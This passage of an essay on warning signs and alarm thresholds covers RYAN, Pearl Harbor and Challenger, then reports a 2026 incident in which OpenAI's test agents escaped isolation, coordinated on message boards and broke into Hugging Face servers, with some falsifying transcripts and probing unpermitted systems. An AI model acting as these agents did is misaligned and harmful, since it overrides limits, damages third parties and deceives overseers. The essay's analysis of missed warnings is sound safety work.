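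The analyst has to trace each report back to the person who first saw the event, then recalculate the probability of failure without that person's reports. Suppose six of the plant's ten signs are present, but two of the six come only from a single inspector. Treating those two as unchecked lowers the probability of failure from 65% to about 5%. The inspector may well be right, but the managers should know how much the estimate depends on that one person.

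### Comparing rules for an alarm

A watch team in a hurry will not multiply ratios, so it needs a simple rule. The simplest is to sound the alarm when any one sign appears, and the next simplest is to require a minimum number of signs. The table shows the results of applying such rules to the ten independent signs over 100,000 plant-years, 100 of which end in failure.

| Signs required | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
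|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65,067 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 7,012 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 1,278 | 7% |
| 5 | 17 | 163 | 34% |
| 6 | 37 | 15 | 81% |
| 7 | 62 | 1 | 98% |

The best row depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a miss. Moving from four signs to five removes more than 1,100 false alarms but adds 11 or 12 misses.

The any-one-sign rule gets worse as the list grows. With 30 independent signs, each falsely present 5% of the time, at least one is present

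1 − 0.95^30 = 79%

of the time, even if no failure is ever coming. People often lengthen a list in order to miss less, and under this rule they end up with an alarm that hardly ever stops. Requiring four of the 30 signs would bring the figure down to about 6%.

Dependence between signs can greatly increase the false alarms from a minimum-count rule while barely changing the number of missed failures. If the plant's ten signs really come in two groups of five, the rule that requires five signs still misses 16 failures, almost the same as before. But it now gives 18,981 false alarms instead of the 163 the managers expected, because either group can set it off alone. A team that has overlooked a common cause may therefore first notice it as an unexplained run of false alarms. Losing trust in the list would be a natural reaction but partly mistaken, because the ten signs still amount to two good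 indicators.

A weighted score works better than a count when the signs differ in strength. Suppose five of the ten signs are as informative as before, while the other five are present in 30% of failure years and 20% of other years. An alarm that sounds for any four signs misses 25 failures and gives about 4,800 false alarms. If each strong sign instead scores five points and each weak one scores one, roughly the ratio Bayes' rule implies, an alarm that sounds at 12 points misses 21 failures and gives about 2,800 false alarms. The improvement comes mostly from ignoring cases with one strong sign and three weak ones, which would have set off the count-based alarm. But somebody has to estimate the weights, which can be difficult.

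### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

The right threshold depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Suppose a catastrophic failure would cost $500 million. Shutting the plant for a week would cost $20 million and, if a failure was coming, would reduce the loss to $100 million. Let p be the probability of failure. Waiting then costs 500p on average, and shutting down costs 20 + 100p, in millions of dollars. Shutting down is cheaper when 400p is greater than 20, or when p is above 5%. In general, managers should act when

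probability of failure × avoidable loss > cost of acting,

so the alarm threshold is the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. In the plant, five signs (12%) justify a shutdown and four (1%) do not.

The formula counts only the loss that can still be avoided. If an alarm comes too late to prevent any loss, acting on it is not justified at any probability, however terrible the failure. The formula also explains why a sensible threshold can be far below 50%. Managers who shut down at a 12% probability of failure will be wrong seven times out of eight and will still save money.

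Operators have options between doing nothing and shutting the plant. A special inspection might cost $1 million and, by finding the fault in time, avert $200 million of the loss. It is therefore worth doing once the probability of failure reaches 0.5%, and four signs are enough to reach that threshold. Any later step must then be judged by the benefit it adds to the inspection.

| Step | Further cost | Further loss averted if a failure is coming | Threshold | Signs needed |
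|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% | 4 |
| One-week shutdown | $20 million | $200 million | 10% | 5 |
| Rebuilding the unit | $40 million | $80 million | 50% | 6 |

A graded response lowers the threshold for the first step, which costs little, and raises the threshold for the second. The shutdown was worthwhile at a 5% probability of failure when it was the only option, but once an inspection has secured half of the benefit, the shutdown needs a 10% probability. In practice the inspection may also change the probability, since the inspectors might find the fault or rule it out. The warning levels for AI incidents follow the same idea, though without stated costs. If a step's threshold falls below the base rate, here 0.1%, managers should take that step every year without waiting for a sign.

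These thresholds are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them, and the avoidable loss is usually the least reliable of those figures. Even if a manager refuses to estimate it, shutting down at five signs but not at four implies that the ratio of cost to avoidable loss is between 1% and 12%.

### Do false alarms wear out the response?

So far we have counted only the cost of the action each false alarm triggers. Many people believe that repeated false alarms also make people stop responding. Suppose the plant's staff act on 90% of alarms under the five-sign rule but on only 70% under the four-sign rule, which sounds far more often. The five-sign rule detects 83 failures in 100, and staff would respond to 75 of them. The four-sign rule detects 95, but staff would respond to only 66, so the more sensitive rule would protect the plant less well.

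American tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on whether people really behave like this, because there are so many of them. The National Weather Service tracks its probability of detection, the share of tornadoes it warned of, and its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado (Trainor, 2015). The false alarm ratio averages 75%, compared with 66% for the plant's five-sign rule and 93% for its four-sign rule.

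The evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes largely from tornado deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a 2009 study, co-written by the economist Dan Sutter, which found that tornadoes kill and injure more people where the recent local false alarm ratio is higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, other things being equal. Two years later, tornadoes struck Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false. The forecaster James Spann has no doubt that the high ratio "killed people" that year, and the Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about the tornado in Joplin, Missouri.

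*Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with the actual false alarm ratios of their counties. Contrary to the earlier research, its findings suggest that the worry about false alarms making the public complacent is exaggerated.

Deaths reflect what people did, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in ways that a statistical model does not fully capture, such as how well the houses stand up to wind. Survey answers come directly from people, but what they say about sheltering may not match what they do when a warning comes at night. People also disagree about what a false alarm is, and some might not count a warning as false if the tornado touched down in the next county.

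It seems reasonable to assume that false alarms do some harm beyond their immediate effects, though not always much. Forecasters appear to have accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to the Monitor's headline, they now miss more storms and give shorter notice, but may be saving more lives as a result. It is unclear how far this applies to rare catastrophes. Residents of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings in a year, whereas the plant's five-sign alarm would sound falsely about once in 600 years of operation if the signs were independent, and about once in five years if they came in two groups. The staff would have much chance to grow tired of the alarm only in the second case.

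### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the Soviet Union began work on RYAN (an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a warning system meant to detect American preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. It ran into most of these problems. In a speech that May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" (National Security Archive, 2018).

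The instruction doesn't mention false alarms. An agency that counts only its misses has an incentive to choose the first rule in the table, under which any one sign is enough. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph for the CIA, traces this attitude to 1941, when Stalin had detailed and timely warnings of the German invasion but explained them away. His successors apparently decided to risk false alarms instead, and RYAN used an explicit worst-case method.

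Some of its indicators were very poor. Fischer reports that the KGB told its London station to monitor the price that blood banks paid to donors, expecting it to rise before a war, although British donors are not paid. Officers were also to look for the mass slaughter of cattle and for lights burning late in government offices. The cattle indicator had a precedent. Before the German invasion, Soviet military intelligence had watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe, because an army heading for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats. Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter fighting, so the sign never appeared, and its absence was falsely reassuring.

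The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is more serious, and some of its entries would have had high likelihood ratios, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage and their distribution to military units. Many others are signs of a busy government, such as a large number of official cars in the White House car park, cancelled trips and speeches, officials who leave dinners early, staff who work on Sundays, and extra guards on public buildings. A hostage crisis or a war in the Middle East could quickly produce all of these. They are one group of dependent signs, and an analyst who counted them as separate evidence would make the same mistake as the manager with ten signs in two groups.

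The catalogue also contains near-duplicates. Early returns from holiday, refused invitations and sudden departures from receptions each appear once for American officials and again for officials of allied countries, who would tend to do the same things in the same crisis. Exercises are the most common innocent explanation for military activity, but they also counted as suspicious, since one entry describes forces at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

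By May 1986 the list had 292 indicators. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer report in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the East Germans, who supplied much of the KGB's foreign intelligence, estimated they could cover 226 of these to some degree. If each of those 226 had been falsely present 5% of the time, about 11 would have been present on an ordinary day.

The way officers reported made matters worse. Schaefer and colleagues quote Gordievsky's account of a "vicious circle", in which officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and Moscow took alarm at the reports and demanded more. A report that an officer will send whether or not he thinks it significant has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moscow could not tell such reports from ones the sender believed, so its demand for warnings produced reports that only looked like evidence. The routine also proved very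 hard to stop. Fischer notes that KGB stations still had to report to Moscow every two weeks when the service cancelled RYAN in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered the exercise a burdensome waste of time. In August 1984 he met KGB experts to discuss their plans for a new detection system, and he recorded the meeting in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). The KGB's Lev Shapkin spoke there of "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators, and Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis at all.

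### How close was war in 1983?

Some historians hold that RYAN helped bring about a near-war over the Able Archer 83 exercise, which ran from November 7 to 11. Miles disagrees, arguing from the files of several former Warsaw Pact states that in 1983 RYAN was a research project on the use of computers in intelligence, and that its managers had not settled which indicators to include or how to weigh them. About a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions "have yet to be taken". Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer and describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment.

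But there is also good evidence of fear among Soviet leaders that does not come from Gordievsky. Just after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said in a public statement collected by the National Security Archive that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. A Soviet general who served in the missile forces recalled that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert. American signals intelligence also detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, according to a memorandum by an American general, Leonard Perroots. The National Security Archive (2025) republished the memorandum after the State Department had removed it from an official history. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations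 with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

Separating two claims resolves much of the disagreement. The first, that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, is well supported by independent sources. There is very little evidence apart from Gordievsky for the second, that they believed this particular exercise was the strike and were about to pre-empt it, and the National Security Archive itself accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The air force alert fits the first claim about as well as the second, since commanders would arm their aircraft whether they were nervous or planning to attack.

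RYAN's own role is even more doubtful. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer, wrote that its reports went into the Politburo's daily briefings, so they could have added to the leaders' anxiety. But East German collection did not begin in earnest until 1985, and no RYAN report from November 1983 has come to light. The programme's list was clearly designed and run in a way that would increase alarm, but nobody yet knows how much it did so that autumn.

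Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, faced the threshold problem from the other side. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* recounts that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, which he later wrote "could always be explained", and that photographs of fully armed fighters in East Germany led to a warning only after a week. He could have recommended that American forces raise their readiness, but he advised against it.

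In this case, a precautionary alert could itself have increased the danger, even though it looks like a minor first step in a graded response. Suppose an alert would avert a tenth of the loss from a Soviet attack, but would also add one percentage point to the probability of a war as destructive as that attack. Even if it had no other drawbacks, the alert would be worthwhile only if the probability of an attack was already above 10%. The same reasoning applies with more force to a Soviet leader considering a pre-emptive strike, which would have started the war it was meant to prevent. Perroots came to think that he had made the right choice without knowing how serious the situation was. In its reply to his memorandum, the CIA conceded that another officer in his place might have recommended the alert, and that this could have had "serious escalatory consequences".

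## Why visible signs are not put together

The plant's managers can use an alarm threshold only if somebody knows about all the signs. Suppose five departments each watch two of the ten independent signs, and six signs are present. Anyone with the full list would put the probability of catastrophic failure at 65%. But no department sees more than two signs, which multiply the odds by only 36 and give a probability of about 3.5%. That justifies a special inspection but not a shutdown, so the plant keeps running even though its staff have recorded enough evidence to justify stopping it.

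Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, people saw signs of trouble but either did not connect them or did not think them serious enough to act on. Historians and sociologists have studied this kind of failure mainly through the first two cases. The record of the Hugging Face intrusion is unusually exact.

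### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The standard account of the Pearl Harbor failure is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter. She used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and Wohlstetter wrote, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy" (quoted in The New York Sun, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*).

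On September 24, 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The Americans had translated the message by October 9. The request now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, and some officers thought the five areas were just a way to keep messages short.

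On November 27, 1941, Washington sent the Pacific Fleet a "war warning" that named possible targets in South-East Asia. The army's commander in Hawaii received a separate warning, expected sabotage, and parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard. On December 7 an American destroyer sank a small submarine outside Pearl Harbor about an hour before the attack. Radar operators then reported a large group of approaching aircraft, but the officer they reached knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry.

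Much of the other evidence pointed elsewhere. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions earlier false alarms and intelligence that suggested the target was Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. In the terms of the plant example, they began with a low base rate and had many weak signs that supported several hypotheses.

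The evidence was also scattered among agencies, and Wohlstetter found that nobody had assembled it. Few people were allowed to read the decoded messages, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among them. Access was restricted because wider distribution would have made Japan more likely to learn of the codebreaking and change its codes.

Other writers put more of the blame on the people who interpreted the evidence. Northridge, in a CIA article also titled *Pearl Harbor*, emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The two explanations are compatible, because an officer who underestimates the Japanese will more readily accept innocent explanations for ambiguous messages. But they call for different remedies. Better distribution of reports would help if the evidence was scattered, and would do little for readers who had already decided that Japan could not attack Hawaii.

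The economist Thomas Schelling added a reason that applies even to people with good information. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he observed that people wait to act until they are certain the emergency is real, and by then it is usually too late. A manager who waits to be sure acts only when the probability of an emergency is close to 100%, although the burden of acting might be small enough to justify doing so at 5%.

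### Betts's argument that failures will continue

In 1978 the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reform could eliminate intelligence failures. He thought that in well-known cases, such as the 1973 war in the Middle East, the leaders who received intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected it. Leaders have to interpret ambiguous evidence quickly, and they rely on what they already believe to do it.

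Betts examined the usual remedies and found a drawback in each. Analysts who always assume the worst will give many false alarms, and the precautions that follow are expensive and may provoke the opponent. Merging agencies brings the evidence together but removes independent opinions. Leaders who hear more opinions may choose the one they prefer. If an official devil's advocate is appointed to argue against the majority view, colleagues soon learn to listen politely and ignore the arguments. Reforms also decay during long periods without an attack. Betts still thought modest improvements were worthwhile, but he wanted governments to plan on being surprised and to make sure they could survive it.

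The plant example supports Betts's general point, since lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses only by adding false alarms. But any particular failure may still have been avoidable. His conclusion is consistent with an agency missing 17 attacks in 100 or missing 60, so it doesn't excuse the agency that misses 60. To judge a particular case, we have to ask what people would have had to give up to respond better, given what they knew at the time.

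### The effect of knowing the outcome

People who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%, even though he had asked them to judge from the account alone.

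Wohlstetter knew about the problem and stressed that a signal becomes clear only after the event. But her distinction between signals and noise is still open to it, because a historian who sorts the evidence this way already knows where the attack came. Likelihood ratios avoid this in principle, since an analyst can estimate them beforehand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Tokyo would have asked for the five-area reports with a probability of 50% if it planned to attack Pearl Harbor and 5% if it did not. The request would then have been 10 times as likely if an attack was planned, so an analyst who had put the chance of an attack there at 1% should have raised it to about 9%. That would probably have justified more air patrols, but it is far from the certainty the message seems to give in hindsight. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which also discusses Pearl Harbor,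 similarly describes the analyst's choice as one between warning now on uncertain evidence and waiting to learn more while the situation changes.

Hindsight bias partly supports Betts, since it makes past failures look easier to avoid than they were. But it can also work against him, because it leads people to see what happened as inevitable, an effect Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". A long list of past surprises can then make the next one look inevitable too. The list is also a biased sample, because a warning that leads a government to strengthen its defences, and the opponent to give up the attack, may be recorded as a false alarm.

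### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Staff can correctly identify a sign, study it for years and decide it is tolerable, and noise does not explain the failure that follows. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster-rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Engineers had first found gas damage to one of these rings in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, though the design did not allow for any. They investigated, concluded that the ring had a large margin of safety and that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and approved further flights. After the coldest launch yet, in January 1985, they found that gas had got past the first ring. On a flight that April, one ring burned through and gas damaged the ring behind it. NASA then formally restricted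 launches because of the joint, but waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and gradually stopped judging it against the original design. Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, and that the official reviews reclassified each anomaly as an acceptable risk. Schedule pressure mattered, but she rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. The signs were also misleading, because damage on one flight might be followed by several flights without any, and once damage was common, another report of it was routine.

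Getting used to a sign can be reasonable, because a sign that keeps appearing without a disaster is weaker than people first feared. The mistake is usually to overestimate what a short run of luck can prove. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there was a 38% chance that the first 24 would all return safely, so the record was compatible with a risk that NASA would never have accepted openly. BP's managers at Texas City had similarly grown used to faults that had not yet killed many people at once.

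The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The discussion of temperature had focused on flights with damaged rings, which had launched on both cool and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights.

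| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

NASA and Thiokol had all of these figures before the launch, so this contrast is not a product of hindsight. Cold weather was a diagnostic sign of danger at the time, and people missed it partly because they left out the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

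### The signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

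The table follows OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and decided.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who saw it then | Explanation or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| About May 26 | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI gives none |
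| June 27 | Suspicious activity on the research network | A monitoring tool, then responders | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | An internal software service fails after heavy use by agents | Monitoring systems, then responders | Responders found that the service was compromised, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
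| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Unusual activity on internal accounts | A monitoring tool, then responders | Responders traced it to ExploitGym but at first saw no link with Hugging Face |

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, two days after taking the compromised service offline. By July 8 agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Institute for Security and Technology later rated the case Level 2 on its six-level scale.

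The intrusion was not attributed until July 20, nine days after it began and about eight weeks after an internal team had seen agents on the internet. That day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives one reason for the delay. People familiar with OpenAI's practices said it often ran several tests at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

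Knowledge of the signs was also scattered among different people. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says that when other responders dealt with the failed service on July 5 and 6, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. A team knew this, but there is no evidence that the people who could have connected it with the later alerts did.

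### What the two reports leave out

Neither report explains why staff interpreted the signs as they did. OpenAI discloses what the on-call staff advised on June 27 but not their reasons. It also does not say what the internal team thought in May or whom it told. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism. Vaughan could reconstruct the NASA engineers' reasoning from a large archive and interviews, but nobody outside OpenAI has had comparable access.

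The scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident and the events of May. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material the team reviewed dates from July 7 or later. The team can therefore describe in detail what the agents did during the attack but say very little about the missed warnings.

Their account of the attack also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and could not question the unreleased model that supplied about 95% of the agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified. OpenAI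 could also remove non-public information from the published text, but the three researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point this out.

METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company under investigation chose its investigators and decided what they could see. This is a fair objection to the arrangement, but not a reason to doubt the main findings, many of which embarrass OpenAI.

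### Which signs were informative at the time?

Read in order, the events in the table seem to lead straight to the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because we know the ending. On May 26, during unrelated research, agents used publicly exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's own site. This looks very much like preparation for the July intrusion, but OpenAI found no evidence of a connection. Reuters heard of two other worrying signs: an agent had apparently left notes for later versions of itself, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish that either was related to the intrusion.

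The messages between agents were also easier to misread than they seem in hindsight. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had seen news reports that agents were "leaving notes" before she began work. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she took this for a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves, or for agents occasionally coming across each other's files. If a specialist could misread the reports after the attack, an engineer who saw one message in May had little reason to suspect that hundreds of agents were working together.

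The June 27 alert is harder to judge. A test of hacking ability would be expected to produce suspicious network activity, so that activity had a low likelihood ratio by itself. But the responders also knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating. This was a failure of a safeguard in actual use, which is the kind of evidence Hopkins gives the most weight in a chemical plant.

Whether staff should have stopped the test depends on costs as well as probability. Suppose stopping it would have cost $100,000 in lost work and an intrusion would do $20 million of avoidable damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an intrusion is greater than 1 in 200. If 1 in 50 alerts of this kind leads to an intrusion, staff should stop the test every time, although 49 out of 50 stops will be unnecessary. If only 1 in 500 does, they should let the test run and investigate. OpenAI has not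 published the number of similar alerts that did not lead to an intrusion, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

Escapes from sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were not new. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 with 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including several kinds of escape and cover-up. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where staff repaired or explained each anomaly and then carried on, but one anonymous remark is not enough to show that the whole company thought this way.

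The clearest warning came on July 5, when responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, which has few innocent explanations. They acted the same day but treated it mainly as a weakness in the software. They reported the flaw to the software's maker, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. This would have been a good response to a single flaw, but it was much less adequate if the problem was what the agents were trying to do, since they would then look for another way. The May observation and the June alert both supported that second explanation, so putting the signs together would have helped most at this point.

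OpenAI also had informative signs that nobody was measuring. After the intrusion, it reviewed old training records and found that its agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The rising rate of this behaviour would have been an ordinary leading indicator, available weeks earlier if anyone had counted it.

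### The argument that nobody will recognise an alarm

Some writers on AI risk think better lists and better communication will not solve this problem. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did not report the smoke.

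Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mostly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will arrive without any such alarm. Sceptics can always say that the latest achievement needed less intelligence than people had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. People close to an invention also misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later.

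The argument is about signs that general AI is near, which are different from signs that an AI system is dangerous. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes the two by calling an AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory a "warning shot". People may agree on a warning shot more easily because it is an event with victims and a date. The smoke experiment may still apply, since an on-call engineer who stops an expensive test unnecessarily risks looking foolish. There is no evidence that this risk influenced anyone at OpenAI.

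One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to. If that is right, a group could agree in advance on a fairly arbitrary sign, practise the response, and then act when the sign appears without waiting for everyone to be convinced. This would avoid Yudkowsky's difficulty only inside an organisation that can give orders. Rival companies and governments would first have to agree on the sign, and he has good reason to doubt that they will.

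### Warnings without a known response

A related argument is that recognising a sign is useless to people who do not know how to respond. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* illustrates this with Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told management that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. On July 15, 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate made several more deep dives before the vessel imploded on June 18, 2023, killing everyone aboard.

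The writers believe that AI developers are in the same position, because nobody has a theory of how an AI system's aims will change as it becomes more capable. They are probably right that such a theory would make signs much easier to interpret. But Titan fits poorly with the claim that no response was available. OceanGate could have stopped diving and scanned the hull, as Lochridge had wanted, without a complete theory of carbon fibre. It had not decided beforehand at what reading it would stop. OpenAI's staff could likewise have stopped the ExploitGym runs on June 27 without understanding the agents' motives, and on July 19 they began doing so within six hours of an alert.

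The argument is stronger when applied to what comes after the pause. A submarine company can replace a hull with a proven design, but a developer that has stopped a test still has to decide when it is safe to resume. The resumption on July 7 shows how easily people can get that decision wrong.

### What companies and governments did afterwards

The intrusion did change what people were willing to do. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed its forthcoming Astra model. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes an OpenAI statement calling the incident a "warning shot for us and the world". Anthropic and Meta disclosed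 smaller incidents of their own.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that addresses part of the argument about responses. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default after such an alert. A false alarm is therefore less embarrassing, since a responder who pauses a test is only following instructions.

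OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it built that monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and it gives no figure for false alarms. If severe alerts are frequent and nearly always harmless, staff will be under pressure to dismiss them within the half hour.

Governments moved more slowly. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, complained that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. California requires some reports but defines reportable incidents narrowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier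 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI never meant to release.

This fits poorly with the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim, because almost everyone involved accepted that the intrusion was a warning. But they accepted it only after the agents had broken into another company, and they disagree about what it warned of. OpenAI describes the behaviour as part of "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company can repair its test environment and resume if OpenAI is right, but the next generation of models will be more dangerous than the last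 if the researchers are.

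## How an opponent can hide, fake or devalue the signs

The analysts who failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor also faced an opponent who was trying to mislead them. Grabo describes a Japanese naval war plan of November 5, 1941, that gave full and accurate details of the coming attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia. It left out Pearl Harbor because the navy issued that part of the order only by word of mouth. If a spy had stolen the plan, it would have drawn analysts' attention away from Pearl Harbor even though it was genuine.

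A countermeasure is any act by the watched party that hides, fakes or devalues an indicator. Unlike a corroding pipe, an army may take countermeasures, and so may a manager whose bonus depends on the figures.

### Four countermeasures

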